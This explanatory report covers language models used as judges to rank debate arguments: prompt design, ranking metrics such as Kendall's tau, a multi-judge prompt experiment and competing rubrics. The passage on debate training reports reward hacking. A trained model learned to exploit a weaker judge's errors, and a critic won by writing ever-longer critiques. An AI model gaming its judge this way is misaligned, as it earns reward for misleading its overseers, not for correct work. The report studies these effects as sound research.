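# Language models as judges of arguments: how the prompt changes the ranking

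## How a language model is asked to rank arguments

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can assess text as well as write it. Researchers use these models to grade summaries, answers to questions and debate speeches, and call a model used this way an LLM judge, or just a judge. Some also use judges to rank the arguments in a debate by strength. The judge receives the question under debate, the arguments and some instructions, which together make up the ranking prompt. It returns a list with the strongest argument first. Two people ranking the same debate can easily write different prompts, and they may get different lists back.

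Debaters call the proposition under dispute a motion. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, had language models write arguments on 50 motions, one of which was "This House would break up dominant technology monopolies." In one of these debates xAI's model Grok 4 argued both sides. Five of its arguments, much shortened:

- A (for): Monopolies keep new firms out and take excessive profits, so resources go to the wrong places. After a break-up, newcomers could compete on merit.
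- B (against): It is wrong that monopolies hold back technology. They pay for research that small firms cannot afford, and a break-up would fragment shared platforms and standards.
- C (against): A government can oversee a few large companies more easily than many small ones, which would all lobby for favours.
- D (for): Dominant firms exploit their users' data without enough accountability. Rivals would have to compete on responsible conduct.
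- E (for): The big platforms aim for addictive engagement and leave people isolated. Smaller networks could build healthier communities.

One of the ranking prompts that Misra and colleagues tried begins by addressing the model as an expert adjudicator in World Schools Debate, a competition format for school teams. It tells the model to stay neutral and ignore its own view of the motion, then gives the task: "Rank the provided debate arguments from strongest to weakest." The motion comes next, followed by three criteria: logic (are the premises true, and does the conclusion follow?), impact (does the argument show why the outcome matters to the people affected?) and relevance to the motion. The prompt then lists the arguments and ends with an instruction to return only a list of labels in JSON, a plain-text format that other programs can read. A complete answer for the five arguments above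 might be B, A, C, E, D, with no reasons and no indication of how much stronger B was than the others.

The five arguments are hard to rank because they concern different subjects (competition, research, lobbying, data and loneliness) and the prompt's one-line instruction doesn't specify how much weight to give impact relative to logic. The ranking therefore depends on a weighting that the user never sees.

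### The parts of a ranking prompt

Prompts of this kind have fairly standard parts, though many lack one or another. The role describes who or what the judge should be. It was a debate adjudicator in the example, and it is "a rigorous logic engine" in another prompt by Misra and colleagues. The criteria are the qualities on which the judge compares the arguments. The rubric is the part of the prompt that states the criteria and, where the judge gives scores, explains what each score means. Rules are more specific instructions about how to apply the criteria. The "logic engine" prompt has one rule to rank arguments lower if they rely on fallacies (errors of reasoning), and another to prefer, between two similar arguments, the one with more nuance or detail.

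The rest of the prompt presents each argument as a record with a label, the side it supports and its text. Some prompts add the argument's angle (economic, legal, moral and so on) or the turn of the debate in which it appeared. A judge may use these fields in ways the user did not intend, for example by favouring one side. The arguments also have to appear in some order. Prompt writers seldom think about this order, but judges can show position bias, a tendency to favour an argument because of where it appears in the prompt.

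The output format can also affect the ranking. Misra and colleagues require every label exactly once in the answer, so the judge cannot declare a tie between C and D even if it has no reason to prefer either. They also forbid commentary, so the judge cannot write out its reasoning in the answer before ranking the arguments.

### Three ways to use a judge

Ranking the whole set at once is called holistic ranking, and there are two other ways to produce a ranking. The simplest is to score each argument separately and sort by score. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) did this with 631 debate speeches. The model judges received one speech at a time and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side, just as 15 human annotators had done for every speech. The stronger judges put the speeches in much the same order as people did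 but gave lower scores. Qwen-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4, as the annotators did, but gave speeches by the old text generator GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Harsh scoring does not affect a ranking if it is consistent, because only the order matters. The coarse scale is a bigger problem, because twenty arguments scored from 1 to 5 will include ties.

In pairwise comparison, the judge needs no scale. It receives two arguments and says which is better, or that they tie. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, used a two-sentence prompt for this, with "A", "B" and "Tie" as the only permitted answers. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows quickly, since n arguments form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 10 for five arguments, 190 for twenty and 780 for forty. A sorting algorithm would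 need far fewer comparisons if the verdicts were transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Judges break this rule, according to the review of earlier work in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), so the number of comparisons needed for a full ranking grows with the square of the number of arguments. The same review says that pairwise comparison agrees better with human raters but is more influenced by superficial traits such as length and tone. Single scores are easier to inflate with text written to fool the judge. Turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking also takes a further step, such as the Bradley-Terry model that Ocampo and colleagues use.

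Holistic ranking needs only one request, however many arguments there are, and it gives the judge the most context. Only a judge that sees the whole debate can tell whether B answers something another speaker actually claimed. But a great many of the comparisons are hidden. Misra and colleagues object that the method reduces all the attacks and defences in a debate to one opaque verdict, in which a preference for a certain style can be mistaken for a judgement of substance.

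### What "strongest" can mean

The word "strongest" in the task line is ambiguous. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) cites a question from a 1969 work on rhetoric: is a strong argument one that persuades its audience, or a valid one that ought to? After surveying the theories, Wachsmuth and colleagues left "strength" out of their own scheme because its definition was unclear, and divided argument quality into three dimensions instead. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) describes this scheme as the most commonly adopted in the field.

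An argument has logical quality, or cogency, if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to draw it. Argument A suits this test because a reader can check each step, from barriers to entry, to wasted resources, to the benefits of a break-up.

An argument's rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is how well it persuades its target audience. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a fitting style and good arrangement contribute to it. Argument E, with its talk of addictive platforms and isolated users, could persuade an audience even if its evidence were weak.

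Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how much an argument helps settle the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes rebutting foreseeable objections. Argument B partly does this, because it answers the other side's claim about innovation.

So a judge could reasonably put A first on logic, E first on rhetoric and B first on dialectic. In practice the dimensions are harder to separate. In a study by Wachsmuth and colleagues, three annotators scored 304 short texts from debate websites. Their scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, so annotators who found an argument well reasoned also tended to find it persuasive. The annotators often disagreed with each other, though. They rated overall quality with one of three possible scores, and all of them chose the same score for only 44% of the texts.

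Romberg and colleagues take disagreement of this kind to be partly inherent in the subject, because several assessments of one argument can be valid and there is no single correct answer. Researchers therefore can't check a judge's ranking against an answer key, but they can check whether it stays the same when it should. That requires a way to measure how far apart two rankings are.

### Comparing two rankings

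The usual measures work by counting pairs. Take the five arguments in alphabetical order, ABCDE, as one ranking and the answer BACED as another. Five arguments form ten pairs. The second ranking has B ahead of A and E ahead of D, the reverse of the first, while the other eight pairs stand the same way round in both. The swap distance is the share of pairs that the two rankings order oppositely, here 2/10 = 0.2. Kendall's τ (the Greek letter tau) is the share of pairs ordered alike minus the share ordered oppositely:

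τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

When there are no ties, τ = 1 − 2 × swap distance, so either can be calculated from the other. Identical rankings have a τ of 1 and a swap distance of 0. A ranking and its exact reverse have a τ of −1 and a swap distance of 1. Two random rankings have, on average, a τ of 0 and a swap distance of 0.5.

A change in one argument's rank can lower τ considerably. If E moves from last place to first and the other arguments keep their order, four pairs reverse and τ drops to 0.2. Because τ weights all pairs equally, swapping first and second place lowers it by the same amount as swapping fourth and fifth. Someone who only reads the top of the list will want other measures as well.

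Real τ values are often well below 0.6. When Misra and colleagues had six judges rank the same sets of forty arguments under the same prompt, the average τ between two judges was 0.337. The average swap distance was 0.331, meaning that two judges put about a third of all pairs in opposite orders. Agreement between different judges under one prompt is called inter-model agreement. Agreement with people can be just as modest. The best judge that Ocampo and colleagues tested, Llama-70B, reached a τ of 0.327 with a ranking derived from human comparisons. That human ranking was rough because only one crowdworker compared each pair.

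### Intended and unintended shift

Whether a low τ between two rankings indicates a problem depends on what changed in the prompt. The pairwise prompt by Ocampo and colleagues has a slot for one adverb, so that the judge decides which argument is "logically", "rhetorically" or "dialectically" stronger. If a user replaces "logically" with "rhetorically" and E moves above A, that is an intended shift, because the user asked about a different quality. If the user only swaps the order in which the two arguments appear, the question is the same and the same argument should win. A change of winner in that case is an unintended shift.

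Some judges are strongly biased toward one position. With the plain prompt for logical quality, Mistral-22B answered "B" in 89.5% of nearly 14,000 comparisons, while human annotators chose "B" in 41%. Exchanging the two arguments would presumably reverse most of its verdicts.

An edit that should change the ranking may also fail to do so. If a judge returns the same order for logic and for rhetoric, its stability is undesirable. Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened with their own prompts, which contained no reminder to set aside the other two dimensions.

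Many edits do not fit neatly into either category. The rule to prefer the more detailed of two similar arguments is intended to change the question, but only for close calls. If it also lifts long arguments over clearly better short ones, that effect is unintended. A user who rewrites the role, criteria and rules all at once cannot tell which edit caused which change in the ranking. Answers can also change without any edit, because two runs of the same judge on an identical prompt can disagree. This rerun noise varies enormously between models. Over three runs of the plain prompt, Llama-70B gave the same answer every time for 95% of the pairs, but Mistral-22B did so for only 49%. A shift no larger than the judge's rerun noise is therefore not evidence that the wording had an effect.

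### Where the order matters

The most direct use is in online deliberation, where many people argue over a policy and a judge's ranking can decide which arguments the others read. Misra and colleagues give an example from a debate with twenty arguments about whether police should need a warrant for searches. One argument in favour held that warrants move the power to search from officers on the street to a process with independent oversight. Five judges ranked it 5th, 7th, 17th, 19th and 20th. A website that displayed the top ten would have shown or omitted this argument depending on which company's model it used, and incidental wording in the prompt could have the same effect.

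AI debate, a proposed method for supervising models more capable than their supervisors, also relies on a judge. One model offers an answer, another criticises it, and a weaker judge decides. The criticism is meant to reveal flaws the judge would otherwise miss. In tests on code and logic problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a significant gain over a judge without a critic in three of five model pairings. The gain depended on the critic being better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the judge checking the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

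Developers can also train models on the judge's verdicts, which can turn a small bias into a large one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for convincing a weaker judge that its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's errors. Adding a critic largely prevented this, and the best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early trials with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer texts. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer to keep the contest balanced, and they think models would probably exploit the judge by default without some restriction of this sort.

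## An experiment with three ranking prompts on the same debates

Misra and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement among judges by rewriting their holistic ranking prompt twice. They ran all three versions on the same debates with the same six judges. Both rewrites give more structured instructions than the original, but the judges agreed less under both. A fourth prompt, which the researchers wrote for a different comparison, produced slightly higher agreement in one type of debate and almost no agreement in the other.

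### The debates and the judges

The debates come from StructDebate, a collection that Misra and colleagues built themselves. It contains 300 debates on 50 motions, with 7,000 arguments. Language models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba and Mistral, wrote all the arguments from the same instructions. Each argument takes one of six angles: economic, legal, moral, political, social or technological.

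Fifty of the debates are "pools" of forty arguments. The models wrote these arguments independently, so none responds to another, and two on the same side may largely overlap. Each argument is two or three sentences long and makes one claim with one reason for it. In the other 250 debates, called "multi-turn", the two sides alternate for twenty turns, and the model writing each turn sees the earlier ones. The side against the motion has to address the previous turn, which is optional for the side in favour.

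The writing instructions also require a plain, analytical style without citations, quotations or metaphors. This keeps the arguments comparable, but it removes much of what separates good arguments from bad ones in real debates. The arguments are all about equally long, and models of this quality probably make few blatant reasoning errors. A judge therefore has to rank twenty or forty competent paragraphs that differ only slightly, so small influences can change their order. Agreement might be higher on arguments written by people, which vary more.

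The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 Chat, Llama 4 Scout and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Several are the fast, cheap models in their families, and larger or newer models might behave differently. To compare the prompts, the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most likely next word and removes most of the randomness between runs.

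The six judges form 15 pairs. Under the original prompt, the average τ over those pairs was 0.337 in the pools and 0.309 in the multi-turn debates.

Having to weigh unlike things, such as wasted resources against lonely users, explains very little of this disagreement. Misra and colleagues also compared the judges' rankings within one angle at a time, so that economic arguments were compared only with other economic arguments. The judges put 32% of the economic pairs in opposite orders, and the figure for the other angles was between 30% and 35%, compared with 33% for whole pools.

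Averages also hide how far apart the judges can be on a single argument. Llama 4 Scout ranked the argument for search warrants, described earlier, 5th out of twenty. GPT-5.2 Chat ranked it last, even though GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from the same family, had written it. In a debate on adding a "None of the Above" option to ballots, Llama 4 Scout ranked one argument 5th and Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked it 19th. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so they are more extreme than most. All of these ranks came from the same prompt, so a website operator who saw such a spread would naturally suspect that the request was too vague.

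### The adjudicator prompt

The first rewrite, which Misra and colleagues label v2, is the World Schools Debate prompt from the beginning of this report. Its opening lines name the role and give "logical coherence, evidence, and impact" as the things to assess. The list of criteria further down has logic, impact and relevance, but not evidence, and the prompt doesn't specify which set takes precedence. Evidence could hardly matter in this collection anyway, because the writers were not allowed to cite any.

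The neutrality clause is an instruction to ignore one's own stance on the motion. The motions include abolishing the minimum wage, mandatory vaccination and preventive detention of terrorism suspects. If the six judges lean in different political directions, their rankings will differ as a result, and a clause that worked should make the rankings more similar.

The criteria are more complex than their one-word names suggest. "Logic" covers whether the premises are true, whether the conclusion follows, and whether the argument explains its reasoning clearly. The first is a question of fact, which the judge has to answer from memory. The second is about reasoning, and the third is about clarity, which belongs to rhetoric in the scheme by Wachsmuth and colleagues. An argument with a doubtful premise, a valid inference and very clear prose could do well or badly on this criterion, depending on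 which question the judge weights most.

The relevance criterion can penalise rebuttals in multi-turn debates. It measures how directly an argument addresses "the specific motion", but a rebuttal addresses the previous speaker first and the motion only through that reply. Argument B in the monopoly debate opens with a denial of an opponent's claim about innovation. A judge who applied the criterion strictly would mark it down for this, although a judge of dialectical quality would give it credit. Finally, the three criteria are numbered but not weighted, so one judge may treat the numbering as an order of priority and another may treat the criteria as equal.

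### The logic-engine prompt

The other rewrite, v3, drops the debating competition and describes the judge as "a rigorous logic engine designed to compare debating points." It also drops the word "strongest"; the judge must instead determine which arguments "successfully supersede or outweigh the others". One argument can supersede another by making the same point better, which must happen often in a pool of forty. It is less clear how an argument about lobbying could supersede one about loneliness. The prompt has no neutrality clause and doesn't mention relevance.

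The first of the four instructions that follow, to read all the arguments before ranking them, probably changes little, since a language model receives the whole prompt before it starts its answer. The second, to rank fallacious arguments lower, doesn't specify how much lower or what counts as relying on a fallacy. Because the answer must contain only the ranking, a user can't tell which arguments a judge treated as fallacious, or whether it looked for fallacies at all.

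The third instruction is to reward "strong mechanisms and high-stakes impacts". In debating, a mechanism is the chain of causes by which a policy would produce the promised result. Argument A, on barriers to entry, has one. But an argument can predict a disaster without giving any reason to expect it, and the instruction doesn't cover arguments that combine high stakes with a weak mechanism or a fallacy. The adjudicator prompt is worded a little more carefully here, since its impact criterion is whether the argument shows why the outcome matters to the people affected.

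The last instruction is to break ties between similar arguments in favour of "more nuance/detail". "Similar" could mean similar in strength, as in an ordinary tie-break, or similar in content. In a pool with several near-duplicates, the two readings lead to different rankings. Nuance and detail can also conflict. "This would probably help some small firms" is more nuanced than a confident list of five benefits, but less detailed.

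The two prompts are still not badly written by ordinary standards, since most people trying to improve a ranking prompt would add much the same things.

### Agreement fell, except near the top

Misra and colleagues report that both rewrites substantially lowered τ between the judges, and that neither improved Spearman's ρ. Spearman's ρ also measures agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, but it is based on the squared difference between each argument's two ranks, so a few arguments ranked very differently can lower it a lot.

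The rewritten prompts slightly improved top-k overlap, which measures how many of the same arguments two rankings place in their first k positions, here the first three or five. Under the original prompt, the top-three overlap was 0.385 in the pools and 0.410 in multi-turn debates, where 1 means that both rankings have the same three arguments at the top. But the rewrites also increased the swap distance over the whole list.

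Judges can settle on the same few winners while τ falls if they disagree more about the order of the rest, because most pairs don't include a top argument. Twenty arguments form 190 pairs, and 136 of them (72%) include none of the top three. With forty arguments, the share is 85%. A rule to promote arguments with a strong mechanism could have this effect if a few arguments clearly have one and the prompt offers little help with ranking the others.

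Misra and colleagues interpret the result as limited agreement on a few top arguments that hides broader instability. That is right for a complete ranking. The order of the other seventeen arguments matters less on a website that shows readers only three, and the rewrites may have been a small improvement there.

### A prompt that defines its criterion

The fourth prompt defines a single technical quality, structural sufficiency, instead of adding guidance about good arguments in general. An argument is structurally strong when it withstands the attacks that other arguments in the debate actually make on it. If X attacks Y, but Z refutes X, then Y is safe again and should rank higher. Under this prompt, the judge must disregard truth, factual correctness, persuasiveness, rhetorical polish, writing style, verbosity and its own agreement with the argument.

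Any change this causes is an intended shift, and it should be large, because the judges' rankings under the original prompt had almost no relation to how heavily each argument was attacked by the others. The correlation was −0.007 in the pools and 0.071 in multi-turn debates.

With a precise definition, judges agreed more in the pools, where τ rose from 0.337 to 0.393, but less in the multi-turn debates, where it fell from 0.309 to 0.064, close to what random rankings would give.

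Even the rise in the pools is doubtful, because the other measures fell, Spearman's ρ from 0.425 to 0.405 and the overlap of the top three from 0.385 to 0.208. Misra and colleagues also counted how many pairs the most deviant judge ordered against the consensus of all the judges. Under the original prompt this was GPT-5.2 Chat, with an average of 204 pairs per pool. Under the structural prompt it was DeepSeek v3.2, with 3,597, which cannot be right because forty arguments form only 780 pairs. Some judges may have returned lists with invented or repeated labels, or there may be a mistake in the calculation. Either way, the gain of 0.056 in τ comes from the same set of answers, so it is weak evidence of an improvement.

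The multi-turn figures are more consistent with each other. The most deviant judge went from differing with the consensus on 49 of 190 pairs to differing on 90. A random order would differ on about 95.

The definition may make the rankings so much worse in debates where arguments do attack each other because the task is too large to do in one step. To apply the definition to twenty arguments, a judge has to consider 380 questions of the form "does X undermine Y?" and then work out which attacks other arguments have already answered. It has to do this without writing anything down, because the prompt again forbids commentary. The same judges agree far better when they score one attack at a time, and Misra and colleagues propose a method that uses those scores instead of holistic ranking.

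Another possible cause is the turn number, which this prompt includes with every argument. Nobody can answer the last speaker, so one judge might rank late arguments high because they were never refuted. Another might rank early arguments high because their allies had time to defend them. Both shortcuts are partly reasonable, and they produce nearly opposite orders. In a pool, where the arguments don't answer each other, the definition is harder to apply, and the judges may have fallen back on a general impression of strength. The effect of turn numbers is a guess, but it would be easy to check by correlating each judge's ranking with them.

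### Which edit did it?

The prompts differ in almost every part, so the experiment cannot show which line lowered the agreement.

| Part | Adjudicator (v2) | Logic engine (v3) | Structural sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | expert debate adjudicator | rigorous logic engine | careful structural judge |
| Basis for the ranking | logic, impact, relevance | superseding or outweighing; mechanisms and high stakes | surviving the attacks in the debate |
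| Judge's own opinion | ignore it | not mentioned | ignore it |
| Fallacies | not mentioned | rank lower | not mentioned |
| Tie-break | none | more nuance or detail | none |
| Data besides label and text | side | side, angle | side, angle, turn |

The bottom row is the easiest to overlook because a data field looks like neutral information, unlike an instruction such as the fallacy rule. But a judge that is given an argument's angle can group the arguments by theme, or favour economic arguments over moral ones throughout. The side label may also have mattered. All five of the disputed arguments that Misra and colleagues print as examples support their motions. With five hand-picked cases this may be chance, but the same pattern would appear if some judges marked down the side proposing a change and others did not.

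Leaving a field out of the prompt may not remove the information. The arguments in the monopoly debate have labels such as arg_2 and arg_15, and among the six that the researchers print, the odd-numbered ones are all for the motion and the even-numbered ones all against. If the prompt included these labels, the judges could infer the turn order, and from it the side, even without a field for either.

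This study therefore doesn't show that fallacy rules or expert roles make rankings less stable. The neutrality clause might have raised agreement while the muddled criteria lowered it by more, and the fallacy rule might have had no effect. Measuring the effect of each part would require changing one part of the prompt at a time.

### Agreement between judges and the effect on one judge

A second limitation is that Misra and colleagues compare different judges under the same prompt, while a user who has already chosen a judge wants to know how much that judge's ranking changes when the prompt does. Agreement between judges doesn't measure this. If a new prompt made every judge reverse its ranking, any two judges would agree as much as before, so the average τ between them would stay the same, but each judge's τ with its own earlier ranking would be −1.

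The inference does work in one direction. If τ between the judges falls, at least some of their rankings must have changed. It is even possible to say by how much at a minimum. Let a and b be two judges' rankings under the old prompt, a′ and b′ their rankings under the new one, and d the swap distance. Two rankings cannot move further apart than the sum of their own movements:

d(a′, b′) − d(a, b) ≤ d(a, a′) + d(b, b′)

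In multi-turn debates, the average swap distance between judges rose from about 0.345 under the original prompt to 0.468 under the structural one, a difference of roughly 0.12. To produce that change, each judge must have reversed at least 6% of its pairs on average, or about 12 out of 190. The true figure could be several times larger, especially since judges rank by a different quality under the structural prompt.

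### Agreement and accuracy

The experiment treats higher agreement as better, which is a reasonable starting point for a user who fears arbitrary results. But judges can also agree because they share a bias. If all six tended to favour longer arguments, or to keep arguments close to the order in which they received them, they would agree more than judges without those habits. A prompt that broke a shared habit would then lower τ and improve the rankings. The results don't show whether v2 or v3 did this.

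To tell the difference, a researcher needs something to compare the rankings with besides other judges. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) builds such a reference from debates in which it is known which arguments attack or support which others. A formula called QuAD gives every argument the same initial weight, then raises an argument's weight for its supporters and lowers it for its attackers. The final weights determine the reference ranking. The paper then turns each debate into a dialogue, has language models rank its arguments under several kinds of prompt (with and without worked examples, and with step-by-step reasoning), and measures how close each model's ranking comes to the reference.

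This design can show that one prompt is better than another for a given judge, while comparing judges with each other can only show that they agree more. But the reference uses QuAD's definition of strength, under which an argument that nobody attacks or supports keeps its full initial weight, however poor its reasoning. A judge that followed the adjudicator prompt and marked such an argument down for a false premise would be scored as less accurate.

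Misra and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering alone does not make holistic ranking reliable. Their results fit that conclusion, but they tested only two rewrites, and did so to compare them with their own method. Both rewrites also require the judge to order up to forty arguments in a single answer, without declaring ties or writing out any reasoning first. These constraints may cause the most trouble, and a rewrite that changed one of them might have done better. The experiment does show that sensible-looking additions to a prompt can increase disagreement between judges, so prompt authors need to check the effect of any criteria and rules they add.

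## Which criteria the prompt names

A user who asks for the best-reasoned arguments should get a different list from a user who asks for the most moving ones. This difference is intended, but its size matters, and so does whether the user knew which quality the prompt selected for. Published rubrics use very different criteria, and anyone who copies a rubric also adopts its criteria.

### Two rubrics for debate

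In *InspireDebate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a scoring system for debates between language models and then trained models to score well on it. The judge prompt names four criteria: emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance to the topic. The judge scores each side from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the side with the higher total wins. An argument that "feels cold or disconnected" gets 0 for emotional appeal.

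Two more criteria have their own procedures. For fact authenticity, a language model splits the speech into individual claims and checks them against web search results. For logical validity, a model translates the reasoning into formal logic and tests whether the conclusions follow. Wang and colleagues call these two criteria objective and the other four subjective.

Touché is a yearly competition for argument software. In its 2025 debating task, systems had to answer a simulated user with counterarguments, using a collection of about 300,000 arguments. Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Touché 2025*, list four yes-or-no criteria, which adapt the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation:

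- Quantity: does the reply contain at least one argument, and at most one of each type of attack and defence?
- Quality: can a reader deduce the reply from the arguments that the system retrieved?
- Relation: does the reply fit the conversation and oppose the user's stance?
- Manner: is the reply clear and precise?

Both rubrics cover clarity and relevance. But no Touché criterion rewards emotion, and nothing in the four-part InspireDebate prompt penalises a claim without support.

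Suppose the user has just defended the big technology platforms, and there are two possible replies. The emotive one: "Tonight a girl of fourteen is scrolling alone in the dark because a trillion-dollar company needs her to. Break it up and give her back her friends." The plain one: "Dominant platforms keep new firms out, so they have little reason to improve. After a break-up, rivals could win users with a better service." The retrieved arguments cover barriers to entry and addictive design, but none of them suggests that a break-up would restore anyone's friendships. A judge might give these scores, which are made up for the example:

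| Criterion | Emotive reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Clarity | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Arrangement | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Relevance | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **InspireDebate total** | **3.1** | **2.7** |
| Quantity | yes | yes |
| Quality | no | yes |
| Relation | yes | yes |
| Manner | no | yes |
| **Touché total** | **2** | **4** |

The emotive reply owes its win under the InspireDebate prompt to a single line. Without emotional appeal it would lose by 2.2 to 2.5.

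Published scores for whole debating systems show how much the effect can vary. Among the ten models that Wang and colleagues compared, their trained version of the small model Phi came third on emotional appeal and seventh on logical validity. The rest of the order changed little, and only 7 of the 45 pairs of models switched order between the two criteria (τ = 0.69), probably because some models were much better debaters than others.

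At Touché, by contrast, the Quality and Relation rankings of seven systems disagree on 15 of 21 pairs (τ = −0.43), according to the official scores given in *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026). The organisers' baseline replied with a retrieved claim word for word, so it scored a perfect 1.00 on Quality but 0.32 on Relation. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.94 on Relation and 0.05 on Quality.

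### How far human rankings move

Human rankings give some idea of how large an intended shift should be. In *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020) collected 1,271 arguments on 20 topics from debate websites. Their corpus, Webis-ArgQuality-20, contains 13,952 pairs, each compared separately for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The crowdworkers had no training in argumentation theory, so they answered simpler questions: which text has "the better logical structure", which has "the better style of speech", and which "would be more useful in a debate".

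The table shows the correlations between the three sets of human scores, alongside those from the smaller expert study by Wachsmuth and colleagues. The middle columns give the crowd figures converted with the formula τ = (2/π) arcsin r, which holds when the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

| Qualities | Crowd correlation | Approximate τ | Approximate swap distance | Expert correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
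| Logical and rhetorical | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Rhetorical and dialectical | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Logical and dialectical | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Changing the criterion reverses about 30% of pairs in the crowd's rankings, and 20% to 23% in the experts', by the same formula. The six judges that Misra and colleagues tested disagreed on the order of about a third of pairs when the criterion stayed the same. The comparison is rough because the arguments were different, but changing the judge seems to affect rankings about as much as changing the criterion affects people's rankings.

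Two distortions affect the crowd figures in opposite directions. One arises because only one worker judged each pair, and random errors make two rankings look less alike than they are. In a test on other data, Gienapp and colleagues found that a ranking from a similarly sparse set of single judgments correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from a full set. If the noise here is similar, the true correlations are nearer 0.65 to 0.74.

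Length has the opposite effect. Longer texts scored higher on all three qualities, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.65, so the rankings agree partly because they all favor longer texts. Controlling for length with the standard partial correlation formula reduces the correlations between the qualities to 0.37, 0.34 and 0.25. Gienapp and colleagues attribute much of the length effect to very short texts that deserved their low scores. This seems right, since the effect is much weaker among texts of more than 100 words. But models are often prompted to rank arguments that are all competent and about equally long. People's rankings of such arguments might well differ more from one criterion to another, perhaps on two pairs of arguments in five.

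The names of the qualities are also broader than the questions the crowdworkers answered. Their example of poor rhetoric was a text with typos, slang and broken sentences. A moving but misspelled argument would probably score badly on "style of speech", although the scheme by Wachsmuth and colleagues includes emotional appeal in rhetorical quality. A judge that correctly applied the full definition would then differ from the human ranking.

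### Whether judges keep the criteria apart

A judge's rankings may match human rankings fairly well on each quality even if the criterion named in the prompt has no effect on them. For example, a judge that always returned the human ranking for logic would correlate at 0.63 with the human ranking for rhetoric. By comparison, the best judge that Ocampo and colleagues tested reached a correlation of at most 0.477 with human rankings.

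A more direct check is to run one judge on the same arguments, changing only the criterion, and compare the rankings. If the rankings for logic and rhetoric have a τ of 0.95, the judge is probably using one general impression for both criteria. If τ is near 0, either the judge separates the two qualities far more than people do or its answers are mostly noise. Running an identical prompt twice would distinguish between these two explanations.

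More detailed definitions may help. Ocampo and colleagues tried a prompt that splits each quality into parts and phrases each part as a comparison, but the judge returns only its final choice, so a user can't see whether it used the parts.

A judge that scores several criteria in one answer, as it does under the InspireDebate prompt, has another opportunity to mix them up. A good impression of an argument's clarity could easily raise its score for arrangement. Wang and colleagues consider the six criteria distinct because none correlates above 0.5 with human judgment. But that is little evidence of how strongly the criteria correlate with each other, which is what would show whether the judge mixes them up.

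### Hidden weights

Even when a judge applies every criterion properly, the ranking depends on how it combines the scores. Suppose it scores argument X at 8 for logic, 4 for impact and 7 for relevance, and argument Y at 6, 8 and 7.

| Weight of logic | X | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 21 | Y |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | tie |
| 3 | 35 | 33 | X |

All three weightings are defensible, and a prompt that lists the criteria without weights leaves the choice to the judge. The judge may not add up scores at all. X wins on logic alone if the judge treats a numbered list as an order of priority, while Y wins if it marks arguments down for their weakest point.

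The Touché scores show how much the choice can matter. The official ranking averages the four criteria, which puts GPT-4.1 first among the seven systems with 0.70 and the copying baseline, which quotes other people's claims, third with 0.62. If Quality counted double, the baseline would come first with 0.69, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 0.59. If Quality didn't count, the baseline would drop to fifth.

The number of criteria of each kind in a rubric can also determine how much weight that kind gets. The final InspireDebate score is a plain average of six criteria, four of them subjective, so the subjective ones carry two thirds of the weight. On this average, the trained Phi model scores 0.769 and the trained Qwen, another small model, scores 0.735. If the four subjective criteria and the other two each carried half the weight, both models would score 0.740. A user who added "tone" and "structure"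 to a rubric that already had "style" would also be giving more weight to one kind of criterion, perhaps without noticing.

Wang and colleagues report that their total correlates at 0.643 with the scores of three human raters, well above earlier systems. This correlation doesn't justify weighting the criteria equally, because the human scores appear to have the same weighting built in. The raters scored the same six criteria, and the human totals in the paper are also plain averages.

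Criteria with equal weights can still affect the ranking unequally. If the arguments in a set score between 6 and 8 on logic but between 2 and 9 on impact, the ranking will mostly follow the impact scores.

There is also no obvious set of correct weights. Gienapp and colleagues suggest weighting their three qualities equally, because a statistical analysis found that all three contribute about equally to a common factor that explains 73% of the variation. But any three measures with pairwise correlations around 0.6 would give this result, since (1 + 2 × 0.6)/3 is 0.73. Nobody in the study judged overall quality, so the study can't show how people weigh the three qualities when they do.

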